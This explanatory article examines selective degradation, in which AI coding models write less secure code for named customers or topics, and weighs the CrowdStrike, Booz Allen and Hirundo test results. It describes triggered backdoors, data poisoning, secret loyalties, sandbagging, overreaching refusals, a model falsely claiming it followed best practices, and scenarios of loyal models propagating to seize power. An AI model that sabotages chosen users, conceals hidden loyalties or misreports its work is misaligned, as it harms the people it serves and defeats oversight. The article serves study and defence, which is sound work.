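# Selective degradation of AI output by user identity or topic as a simple means of sabotage

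## What selective degradation is and why it needs little skill

Selective degradation occurs when an AI model produces worse output for requests that mention a certain user, customer or topic, though the task is the same and the model could do better. It has been studied mostly in large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. CrowdStrike, a US security company, described the pattern in code from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), and other companies have since looked for it in more Chinese models. The pattern has drawn attention as a possible means of sabotage because someone able to shape a model's training could perhaps make it write flawed software for chosen victims and sound software for everyone else. The model would need very little skill to do this.

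### One request, two programs

Suppose a developer asks a model for a small website where members of an association can register, log in and update their address and telephone number, with an administrator's page that lists all the members. The developer sends the request twice. The two versions are identical except that the second begins with a line naming the tenants' union the code is for.

Both programs run. When a browser asks for the administrator's page, the first program checks whether the visitor has logged in as an administrator and sends everyone else back to the login form. The second program has the same form and page, and it correctly stores the members' passwords in scrambled form, but it never makes that check, so a stranger can open the membership list by typing the page's address into a browser. A volunteer who tries out the site will register, log in, open the list and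 find that everything works. The fault shows only when somebody who has not logged in tries the address, and that person can then see the names and home addresses of the whole union.

The union example is hypothetical, but DeepSeek-R1 produced something similar when CrowdStrike gave it a prompt about Uyghurs. The model built a complete website with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but no working login check.

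A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing login check or a hard-coded password. A hard-coded password is written into the program's code, where anyone with a copy can read it. Neither flaw stops a program from doing its job, so a customer who tests only whether the software works will accept it.

### Baselines and gaps

A single pair of programs proves very little, because models write insecure code for everyone. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported on a test in which the researcher Ilya Kabanov gave four leading models 200 coding tasks. The newest models' code worked in 83% to 95% of cases, but it both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for in only 24% to 36%. With insecure code this common, the tenants' union may have received it by chance. Checkmarx, a company that sells software security, paid for the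 study but said it had no hand in the tests or the conclusions.

To tell a pattern from chance, researchers send a model many matched pairs of prompts, identical except for the cue, the words on which the degradation may depend. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, used 190 programs for each customer and changed only the phrase that named the customer. Researchers then calculate the vulnerability rate, the share of answers that contain a vulnerability. The baseline is the rate with no cue or with a neutral one, such as a football fan club. The gap is the rate with the cue minus the baseline.

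People report such gaps either in percentage points or as a relative increase. If 10 of every 100 programs are vulnerable at baseline and 15 of every 100 are vulnerable with the cue, the gap is 5 percentage points. The relative increase is the gap divided by the baseline, or 50%. On a baseline of 50%, the same 5 points would be a relative increase of only 10%. Points give the number of extra flawed programs a customer receives in every hundred, which is usually what the customer wants to know. The relative increase shows how strongly the cue acts compared with what goes wrong anyway. CrowdStrike described a rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%, but the rise is 8.2 points, or about 43% in relative terms.

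### How a customer's name can reach the code

A customer's name can affect how a language model writes a login check because the model builds its answer a small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text that comes before. That text includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or developer places ahead of the user's request, which often say whom the model works for. The model computes each piece using its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Nothing in this computation separates the words that describe the task from the words that describe the customer. Whether the model writes equally good code for everyone therefore depends on its training, and only testing can establish it.

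*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines pre-training in its glossary as the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and post-training as the later work that refines its abilities and behaviour. Developers use post-training to make a model follow instructions and to keep it off certain subjects where the law or the company requires this. Either stage could create a link in the model's weights between a group's name and worse work, whether or not anyone intended it.

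### Three conditions and some hard cases

Output is selectively degraded when the task is the same with and without the cue, the result is worse with the cue, and the model can do better, as its baseline answers show. The gap counts whether it was accidental or planned, because a test on matched pairs measures the same thing in either case.

A model that builds a website for a football club but openly refuses to build one for a tenants' union technically meets all three conditions, and the union has good reason to complain. But refusal is a weak form of sabotage, because the union knows at once that it has no website and can go to another model or a human programmer. That is one reason to count refusals separately from flawed answers. Another is that if a model turns down many requests from one group, the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample to compare with the baseline.

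A politically slanted answer usually fails the first condition. Asking a model about the status of Taiwan is a different task from asking about the status of Portugal, so there is no baseline answer to the same question. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore treat ideological bias as a separate category in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems. They consider it fairly easy to find because it appears whenever an evaluator asks about sensitive subjects. But if a model gives an unnamed user a correct account of a treaty, and gives a garbled one to a user who asks the same question but mentions working for a ministry, it has degraded its answer selectively, whether or not the answer is slanted.

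A user who writes in Tibetan might get worse code than a user who writes in English for the same task. The model may have seen too little Tibetan, in which case the third condition isn't met. The user is still worse off, and people might fairly criticize the developer, but the remedy is more training data rather than a search for hidden links. Testers can avoid confusing the two cases by keeping every prompt in one language and changing only the customer's name.

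A model that does badly on every test fails the second condition, because its results are as poor without the cue as with it. If the model is able to do better, researchers call this sandbagging, which Bengio and colleagues define as performance below a model's capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. A sandbagging model does respond to signs that it is being tested, but the examiner gets the bad answers. Sabotage that lowers a model's ability across the board is different from sandbagging, and Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch it with ordinary performance tests. Those tests work poorly against a fault confined to a few customers.

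### The model's skill and the attacker's

Discussions of this kind of sabotage often conflate the skill of the model that writes the bad code with the skill of the person who arranged for it to do so.

The model only has to recognise a cue and write a worse answer. It already processes the whole prompt, so it can easily recognise a mention of a US defence contractor, and Kabanov's results suggest that models readily produce insecure code without encouragement. The weights only need to add a connection between the two. The model need not plan anything or estimate its chance of being caught. It need not know that the tenants' union is in a dispute with a landlord who would like to see its membership list. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* calls such a connection an "executed reflex", in which the attacker decides in advance both what triggers it and what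 follows.

The attacker has to implant this reflex, and the standard terms for doing so come from computer security. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "poisoning" for attacks that interfere with a model's training, for example by slipping malicious examples into the data. A backdoor is a deliberately implanted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, the cue that the attacker trained the model to react to. NIST gives the example of an image-recognition system that assigns the label an attacker wants whenever a picture contains a small square of white pixels. In a coding model, the trigger can be a customer's name.

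How hard selective degradation is depends on the attacker's access. The model's developer can do it without breaking into any system. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider can plant text in public sources that developers collect for pre-training, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the desired effect. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them.

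A customer's name has a practical advantage as a trigger because the victim supplies it. If the trigger is a secret password, someone must get it in front of the model while it is working. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a state using its agents inside companies to insert a password into the right files. The attacker does not need to do this if a contractor writes its own name in the system prompt. The drawback is that an auditor who types the same name will set off the same behaviour.

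### Reflexes and loyalties

Selective degradation requires little of a model compared with secret loyalty, a more ambitious threat. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model.

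Kwon and colleagues describe such loyalties along two dimensions. Breadth of activation is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows. It may take one password or phrase to activate it, or the model may look for an opening in every conversation. Breadth of action is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active. The model may always do the same thing, such as inserting one kind of vulnerability, or it may work out what would help its principal most.

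Selective degradation lies near the narrow end of both dimensions. It can be broadened on the first without much change in what the model must do. "Any American organisation" covers far more conversations than one union's name, but a model can still recognise it from the wording of a prompt. Broadening it on the second demands more of the model. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) mentions a model that inserts a vulnerability only where a reviewer would have trouble detecting it. The action is still fixed, but the model has to judge what a human reader would overlook.

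In the most sophisticated cases, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a loyal model must represent who its principal is and what that principal wants, recognize opportunities, weigh the risk of detection and choose a suitable action. The attacker gives it only a goal. Banerjee and Aarne thought basic backdoors were already feasible. They believed models still lacked the awareness and independence for this kind of loyalty, but expected that to change in the near future. They add that the attacker's method may be the same in both cases, so poisoned data that produces a crude habit in one model could produce scheming in a more capable one.

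Some narrow loyalties require a model to do more than spot a name. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician by encouraging users toward extreme acts, but only when a user showed signs of extreme views that would, if acted on, benefit that politician. To activate correctly, the model had to infer the user's opinions. The paper's general definition is still useful for the simpler case. It defines a narrow loyalty as a measurable rise over the baseline in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, occurring only when the activation condition is present. With "vulnerable code" in place of "outputs that favour the principal", the definition describes a gap on matched pairs.

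However, the replacement leaves out the principal, and therefore any claim that someone benefits. A gap is evidence of a secret loyalty only if someone implanted the gap on an actor's behalf. Training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody ordered and that serves no one, and the two may look alike from the outside.

Selective degradation requires little ability from the model, so the debate is about other questions, starting with whether the gaps that companies have measured are real or result from the choice of tasks and the way testers graded the code. If the gaps are real, it matters whether anyone intended them, because a customer can respond to an accident with better testing but has reason to distrust a developer who planned one. A saboteur would need to consider how easy a gap is to implant and whether the victims would notice, since they normally see only the program they asked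 for and never a comparable one written for another user or topic. It is also far from clear how much damage a few extra percentage points of vulnerable code would do, when so much of the code that models write for everyone is already vulnerable.

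## Four views of how much it matters

People who have read the same test results recommend very different responses. Some want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work altogether. Others would allow them after testing, and a few doubt that the tests support the testers' conclusions. Researchers who study secret loyalty generally accept that someone could use a model to give chosen customers sabotaged code, but they expect the worst dangers to come from more capable models. None of the companies that measured gaps has shown that a developer planned one, so everyone has to choose a response without knowing whether the gaps are deliberate.

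### Keeping untrusted models out

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) makes the fullest case for a ban. The company is a large US contractor that sells AI and cybersecurity services for defence, civil and national security work. It compared four Chinese models with one American model and concluded that the US government should block Chinese and other untrusted models from government work and critical infrastructure. It admits that it has no proof that anyone deliberately introduced the flaws it found.

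The argument doesn't need that proof, because an intruder can use a missing login check whether a Chinese official ordered it or it came about by accident. Customers also can't count on catching such flaws. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that standard scanners missed many of them, and that the code passed ordinary review but failed under security testing. The appendix adds that most large companies run each acceptance test only once before they buy, and a single run can't reveal a difference that shows only in averages. Booz Allen also expects that once developers have built a model's output into their products, nobody will be able to trace it or undo the damage.

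Booz Allen concludes from these premises that nobody should use a model in sensitive work until someone has shown it to be trustworthy. It compares the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese manufacturers whose cheap telecommunications products gained a foothold in the United States over about a decade before the government acted. Replacing that equipment has cost billions of dollars, and the work was still going on in 2026. The company therefore reasons that keeping the models out now is far cheaper than hunting for their code later. It also points out that China already keeps US models out of its own government's work, so a US ban would only match Chinese policy.

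Its advice to ordinary businesses is less strict. They could use foreign models for sensitive code if someone had tested the models independently, a contract governed their use and the business kept monitoring them. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, said in a comment for Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* that American companies shouldn't write code with Chinese models at all, and that the federal government shouldn't buy software from companies that use Chinese coding tools. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) had already presented CrowdStrike's DeepSeek test as a sign that China's open models pose a growing threat of influence and cyber espionage.

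Hirundo starts from the same premise but proposes repairing the model. It sells a platform for machine unlearning, which removes unwanted behaviour from models whose weights are public. Luria, writing for the company, argues that whatever the cause, the customer ends up with an ordinary-looking app that is easier to attack. Telling Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to follow good security practice did not close the gap, and running the model on one's own servers is no protection, because the weakness is in the code that the model writes. Luria's remedy is to edit the weights. After Hirundo removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the gaps it had measured disappeared. If such repairs work, a customer can accept Booz Allen's account of the danger and still keep the model.

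Both companies stand to gain if customers take their advice. Booz Allen writes that it has invested in the tools needed to analyse foreign models, and Hirundo sells the repair. This is a reason to check their measurements, though it doesn't weaken their reasoning. They sometimes use stronger words than their evidence supports. Booz Allen calls the flaws "tradecraft", a term for spies' methods, and Luria calls earlier findings early evidence of backdoors, although those findings don't show that anyone implanted one.

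The argument supports caution about particular models better than it supports a rule based on country of origin. In Booz Allen's own test, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not write worse code for the US government, yet the proposed ban would cover it. Booz Allen could reply that Kimi refused politically sensitive tasks like the other Chinese models, and that all four developers work under the same laws. Booz Allen also found that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, even for neutral customers. But that baseline weakness would justify avoiding any model that writes insecure code, wherever it came from.

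### Testing for an accident

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to say why DeepSeek-R1's code got worse, but it thought deliberate training unlikely. It found it plausible that the cause was training the model to comply with Chinese regulations, which require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. Such training may teach a model to associate something bad with certain names, such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. If that association also affects tasks unrelated to politics, the model writes worse code for the named groups even though nobody intended it. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects.

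If this is right, a ban on Chinese models would address the problem poorly. Developers everywhere train their models toward some set of values, and CrowdStrike thought that other models might have similar weaknesses with their own trigger words. Nobody could list those words in advance, because nobody chose them. A public benchmark also won't contain the names of a company's own clients. CrowdStrike warns that generic benchmarks are not enough, and advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it.

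Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who previously worked at the RAND Corporation, takes a similar view of the cause. He told Fox News that Booz Allen's study seemed credible and its findings didn't greatly surprise him. But he thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers, and attributed the gap to training that aligns models with the Communist Party. He also expected the difference in security to be small in practice. Heim did not rule out sabotage, and cited Anthropic's experiments with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger such as a particular year appears and then to write insecure code. He also warned that coding agents may be able to identify a customer from the files they work on.

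CrowdStrike's remedy applies whether or not its explanation is right, but customers need the resources to carry it out. They would have to test many matched pairs, repeat each several times, and guess which words to vary. A hospital might think to test its own name but not the name of the charity that funds one of its wards.

Good test results are also more reliable if the gap is an accident, because training by itself doesn't adapt to the defenders' tests. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker can learn how the defenders test and keep adjusting the model until it passes. But the threat of punishment may deter an attacker, who has money, a career or freedom to lose, and tampering may leave traces in logs and data that investigators can follow. Neither helps against an accident. The cause therefore matters to a government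 choosing a response, even if the customer's program is equally weak in both cases.

If CrowdStrike is right that political training also weakens code, an evaluator who looks only at the political answers will underestimate the harm. That would also be a problem for Banerjee and Aarne, who rank ideological bias as the least worrying kind of subversion. They add that bias is much harder to remove than to find, since developers can't easily trace it to particular training examples or take it out without making the model less capable. On that last point, Luria found that Hirundo's edited model still built working apps as often as the original on a set of other coding tasks.

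### Waiting for better evidence

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, thinks Booz Allen's evidence supports neither its claim that the customer's identity caused the difference in output nor the extension of that claim to Chinese models as a class. He told Fox News that all sorts of changes to a prompt can shift a model's output, so a shift is not alarming in itself. He called Booz Allen's prompts unnatural because they contained political or institutional keywords, such as a statement that the user works for the FBI, which an actual government employee would be unlikely to type. The company also had not published enough for others to verify the causal claim.

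He also opposes banning open models because he thinks a ban would harm innovation and national security. He uses Chinese and American open models daily, and would rather see US and European companies release better ones.

Booz Allen replied that adding specific context to a prompt is best practice in both defensive and offensive evaluations. That answers part of the objection, since an artificial prompt can show that a model reacts to a customer's identity. It can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, which depends on how often identifying words reach the model. That may be more often than Olejnik's FBI example suggests, because an employee needn't type them. Booz Allen notes in its appendix that companies commonly set up coding tools with several sentences in the system prompt about who the assistant is.

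Olejnik's argument about causes is stronger. A tester can attribute a gap to the customer's identity only by holding everything else constant. Booz Allen's short prompts changed only a phrase about the customer, but its longer descriptions of American and Chinese engineers also mentioned different security standards, while the neutral description mentioned none. This objection doesn't apply to Luria's later test, which varied only the customer, but that test covered a single model.

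The claim about Chinese models as a class has the least support. Booz Allen included only one American model, Claude, which isn't enough to show how American models behave in general. One of the four Chinese models didn't show the effect. Booz Allen describes its results as a snapshot from a single experiment, but still recommends a restriction by country of origin.

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an edition of a cybersecurity newsletter on Lawfare, Uren (2025) made a different criticism of CrowdStrike's test, suspecting the company of picking its most striking results. CrowdStrike had given a vulnerability rate for an industrial control system based in Tibet, but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. Uren assumed those rates were lower. The suspicion is reasonable, because CrowdStrike tried more than a hundred combinations of words, and the largest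 difference among so many usually exaggerates the typical one.

Uren is only partly a sceptic. He called the finding genuinely concerning and thought that worries about the side effects of political training in Chinese models were justified. He compared DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, which had insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. He thought both cases showed that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. But the Republican congressman Darin LaHood cited CrowdStrike's research as evidence that the Communist Party would use any tool to undermine US security, and Uren thought this was not entirely justified on technical grounds.

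Olejnik and Uren criticised other people's tests but reported none of their own. If they are right, there is little evidence of a general problem, but a gap may still exist, and customers keep using the models while they wait for better studies.

### Crude sabotage and loyal models

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note on data poisoning, worries that someone could use AI systems to seize power, a larger harm than weak code. In January 2026 he wrote that poisoning attacks could lead to this once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that did nearly all of a company's research could tamper with the training of its successors. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on, until all of the company's systems served the same principal and could seize power on that principal's behalf. A model that only inserts a certain flaw for a certain customer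 would not start this process, because it has no goal to pass on.

Davidson lists three attacks that concern him most, and sabotaging code for chosen customers is not among them. Two are secret loyalties, one of which is activated by a password. The third is a password that makes a model drop its safety restrictions and obey whatever instructions follow. This behavior is about as simple for a model as inserting flaws for certain customers. Davidson finds it a lot less worrying than a secret loyalty but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. An employee with the password could use the unrestricted model to build a secret loyalty into later models, or to take over the AI systems that monitor for misconduct. So even on Davidson's account, a simple triggered behavior can contribute to a catastrophe if it gives someone control of something important.

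Dave Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Onni Aarne, has separately set out three conditions that must all hold before a secretly loyal model can cause catastrophic harm:

- **Loyalty.** The principal must be able to train the model to be loyal in the intended way. The model has to understand the goal, and the training must not produce some broader tendency, such as general malice, that would give the attacker away.
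- **Concealment.** The model must be able to hide its loyalty from its developer and other legitimate overseers.
- **Capability.** The model must be skilled enough, and in the right position, to advance the principal's goals. For a catastrophe, Banerjee thinks it would have to automate AI research, persuade people with superhuman skill or control robots and other physical systems. Any one of these would be enough.

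Banerjee believes developers' models already meet the loyalty condition or nearly do, and expects them to meet the capability condition when they can automate AI research. He is least sure about the concealment condition. He expects attackers to wait for automated research before trying to implant a loyalty, and worries most about loyalties that are active in many circumstances or leave the model free to choose its actions.

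Sabotage of one customer's code easily satisfies the loyalty condition, because the model has no goal to misunderstand. Banerjee cites experiments, including Lamerton and Roger's work on narrow loyalties, in which the trained behaviour did not spread to other situations. Such sabotage is also easier to conceal, because the model has no plans to hide, although the flawed code still has to get past reviewers. It falls short on capability, since adding a flaw such as a weak login page doesn't give anyone control of AI research or a robot army.

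*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes much the same distinction. It treats an attack that gives a model one narrow goal, such as hacking into a particular bank account, as likely, but as a familiar kind of misuse that needs no separate discussion. It also describes a form of loyalty in which a model does much better work when it thinks a task comes from its principal. An auditor who compared the principal's results with everyone else's would see a gap in quality, with only the principal getting the model's best work.

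Kwon and colleagues see more reason for concern now. They argue that the preconditions for secret loyalties already exist, because AI models serve military personnel on classified networks, support targeting decisions, and write and review large amounts of software. Researchers have shown separately that an attacker can poison web-scale data at modest cost, that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and that traits can pass from one model to another through filtered data. Based on early experiments, Kwon and colleagues think narrow loyalties are feasible, but they leave open whether current methods can produce broader ones.

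They also give a reason to take the simple kind seriously. A narrow loyalty that is little more than a reflex may leave a fainter trace inside the model than a goal would. Davidson thought that, at the time he wrote, testing a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed to find the narrow ones under realistic conditions.

Banerjee and Aarne go further in the hypothetical story that opens *AI Integrity*. Late in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent so that it introduces subtle bugs only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. They keep the rate of bugs within the normal range for AI-written code. Researchers at the developer notice nine months later, after attackers have used the flaws to gain control of financial, military and industrial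 systems. Nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so the United States has to rewrite years of software.

The agent in the story writes bugs when it encounters a trigger, and it is not loyal to anyone. The disaster comes from how widely it is used, since a handful of agents write nearly all new code at the leading technology companies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a catastrophe requires a model with goals and judgment, unless "catastrophe" means only a seizure of power. The story is not evidence that such an attack would succeed, but it shows that crude sabotage might become more dangerous just because more people rely on the same model. The attack would still need a model that is good enough for most developers to use and can write bugs that reviewers miss.

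### What would favour each view

Part of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof, which no test can settle. Booz Allen would keep a model out of sensitive work until someone proves it trustworthy, while Olejnik wants the models' accusers to publish more evidence. The other disagreements are mostly factual.

| Question | "Yes" would favour | "No" would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Do independent testers find a gap when only the customer changes and the prompts resemble those in real use? | Taking precautions, by exclusion or by testing | Waiting for better evidence |
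| Do Chinese models as a group have such gaps while other models do not? | Excluding models by country | Testing each model, wherever it comes from |
| Did a developer intend the gap? | Excluding that developer's models | Testing the model, or repairing its weights |
| Can an outsider implant a gap cheaply? | Testing all models, including American ones | Choosing models by how far one trusts the developer |
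| Can ordinary customers detect a gap? | Testing by the customer | Excluding models that nobody has shown to be safe |
| Do the extra flaws lead to many more successful attacks? | Urgent action against crude sabotage | Heim's expectation of a small practical difference |
| Does a catastrophe require a model that pursues a principal's goals by its own judgment? | Concentrating on loyal models, as Davidson and Banerjee do | Treating a widely used model with a crude backdoor as a catastrophic risk too |

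Proof that a developer degraded output on purpose would change the debate more than any other finding. CrowdStrike's and Heim's explanation would no longer apply to that developer, and customers would have less reason to trust their own tests, because the developer could have prepared the model to pass them. The size of the measured gap would also matter less, since a developer who had planned a small gap could widen it in the next version.

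If the gaps are accidental, the case for a ban depends on whether customers can find or repair them. A bank with a security team might be able to do this for a model it uses every day, but a small contractor that buys finished software may not know which model wrote the code.

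## Tests of code written for groups and governments that Beijing opposes

Three companies have published most of the evidence that Chinese models write less secure code for customers whom the Chinese government opposes. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, Booz Allen compared five newer models in May 2026, and Hirundo tested a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in October 2026. All three reported gaps. The strength of this evidence depends on how many programs each company tested, how it graded them, and how many comparisons it made before choosing which to publish.

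### 121 versions of a system prompt

The press reported CrowdStrike's results in September 2025, and the company published its own account in November. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service, so no filter outside the model could alter the answers.

The test used 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Every system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added a phrase about the customer, a phrase about a place or group, both, or neither. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

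The figure of 121 configurations fits the published list of phrases, which has 13 named organisations, 11 general descriptions such as "a financial institution", and eight places or groups. If the company combined each general description, or none, with each place or group, or none, it would have 12 × 9 = 108 configurations. Using each named organisation on its own would add 13, for a total of 121. Tibet would then have appeared in 12 configurations.

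CrowdStrike had another language model grade the 30,250 programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its grades, a human graded 85 randomly chosen responses. The model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of programs it flagged that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs it caught, was 0.89.

A judge that is wrong 9% of the time can still be useful for measuring a gap of 8 points if its errors affect all customers equally, because such errors make the gap look smaller. If the judge catches 91% of the vulnerable programs and passes 91% of the sound ones, a true gap of 10 points will show up as 8.2. Errors that depend on the cue are more worrying. A program for a Tibetan bank may well have the word "Tibet" in its comments or page titles, and the word could affect the judge, which is also a language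 model. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding such words from the judge. The 85 human ratings average less than one per configuration, which is too few to rule the problem out.

### The Tibet figure

CrowdStrike's headline rise, from 19% to 27.2%, came when the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs machinery such as pumps or power stations) in Tibet.

Fifty tasks, each sent five times, make 250 responses, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68 programs. The baseline rate would have given 47 or 48, so the best-known figure in this debate reflects a difference of about 20 programs.

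If somebody ran the same test again, both rates would come out a little different, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ responses, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With rates of 0.19 and 0.272 and 250 responses for each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.75 percentage points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. If the cue had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The data are consistent with a true gap of about 1 to 16 points.

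That would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one cue, but it could compare 120 configurations with the baseline. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, about six of the 120 would pass the 5% test, and the highest rate among them would probably be around 25%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A gap then has to be about 3.5 standard errors, or 13 points here, and the Tibet gap falls well short. It would fall short even if the baseline rate were known exactly, since the gap would then be 2.9 standard errors.

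A more careful analysis might still find a significant difference. The calculation above treats the 250 responses as independent, although both conditions used the same 50 tasks. If ten of the tasks always led to vulnerable code and the other 40 never did, the baseline would be 20% in every repetition, and even a small rise would be evidence of a real effect. Real tasks are less extreme, but some are surely harder to do securely than others, so comparing the results task by task would reduce the standard error.

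CrowdStrike could also have combined all the prompts that mention Tibet. Twelve configurations would give 3,000 responses, and the standard error of a difference between two groups of that size is about 1 percentage point. The company writes that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. If this statement rests on combined results, it is much better evidence than the single figure. But the company published neither the tests behind the statement nor a table of rates for its 121 configurations, so others cannot check it.

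The 8.2-point gap may also combine the effects of mentioning Tibet and mentioning an industrial control system, because the 19% baseline is for prompts that mention neither. Press reports in September 2025 gave a baseline of about 23%. If that was the rate for industrial control systems with no place named, it is the right comparison, because only the place changes. The gap would then be about 4 points, little more than one standard error, and could easily be due to chance.

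Those early reports also gave a higher rate of flaws for prompts naming the Islamic State than for those about Tibet. Almost every government opposes the Islamic State, so the effect in DeepSeek-R1, if real, isn't limited to groups that only Beijing opposes.

Uren's complaint about the missing rates for Taiwan and Hong Kong matters more because one configuration could stand out by luck. Those rates would show whether the Tibet result is part of a pattern or just one of the largest of 120 differences.

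CrowdStrike tested several other models and discussed two Western ones, but it published only baselines for those two, so readers can't tell whether they too write worse code for an industrial control system in Tibet. The company reports that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even larger gaps, but it doesn't say how large.

### Refusals and a website for Uyghurs

DeepSeek-R1 differed most clearly from the Western models in its refusals. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

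DeepSeek-R1 writes out a reasoning trace before it answers a request. In some of the traces that ended in refusal, CrowdStrike found passages such as "Falun Gong is a sensitive group. I should consider the ethical implications here." The traces then turned to the technical side of the request and laid out a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but the final answer was a single sentence declining to help. Because there was no filter between the model and the testers, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusal came from the model's weights and called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

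Refusals also make the vulnerability rate harder to interpret. At a 45% refusal rate, only about 137 of every 250 requests would produce code. The remaining programs would look safer than they should if DeepSeek-R1 mostly refused the difficult tasks, and less safe if it mostly refused the easy ones. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it counted refusals.

The company published two examples of bad code. One task was to handle PayPal payments in PHP, a common language for websites. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt didn't mention a customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, read users' data in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP, but still wrote that it had followed PayPal's best practices. The invalid PHP would make poor sabotage, because a customer who tried to run the program would notice at once.

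The other example is the Uyghur website without a working login check. CrowdStrike made it in a follow-up, using a longer prompt that combined many of the words it had already found to have an effect. It repeated the request several times, and every version had severe flaws. In 35% of them, passwords had weak protection or none, though the version CrowdStrike pictured stored them properly. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but far less serious ones. These examples illustrate well what a degraded program looks like, but they are weak evidence of how often one occurs, because CrowdStrike did not say how many attempts it made, and a prompt full of sensitive words differs from one about football in more than the customer's name.

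### Five models and an American customer

Booz Allen tested whether the pattern extended to newer models and to code written for the US government. It compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Like CrowdStrike, it added a phrase to the system prompt, and it used 27 versions.

Booz Allen's list of versions improved on CrowdStrike's by including a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a restaurant as neutral customers. These can show whether code changes merely because the prompt names a customer. Booz Allen also included the Islamic State, to see how models treat a group that is banned almost everywhere.

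The main result is how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the model was told that the code was for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%, so the American model wrote somewhat safer code for the American government.

The 130% figure is hard to interpret. Booz Allen describes it as 130% more vulnerabilities, but labels the chart a change in "vulnerability score" and elsewhere refers to "vulnerability density", which would account for a program's length. The difference matters because a model might write a longer program for a government agency, and a longer program has room for more flaws even if each page is just as safe. The company gives no formula for the score and no starting value for these prompts, so a rise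 from one flaw per program to 2.3 would look the same on its chart as a rise from ten to 23.

The chart also has no error bars, and the samples may have been small. The report mentions more than 2,800 trials, a figure repeated in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, while the technical appendix gives 3,389 test runs. The numbers are compatible, but Booz Allen doesn't explain the difference. More importantly, after refusals it could score only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities. If these had been spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the prompt, each combination would have had seven or eight programs. The company repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the combinations behind the chart may have had more.

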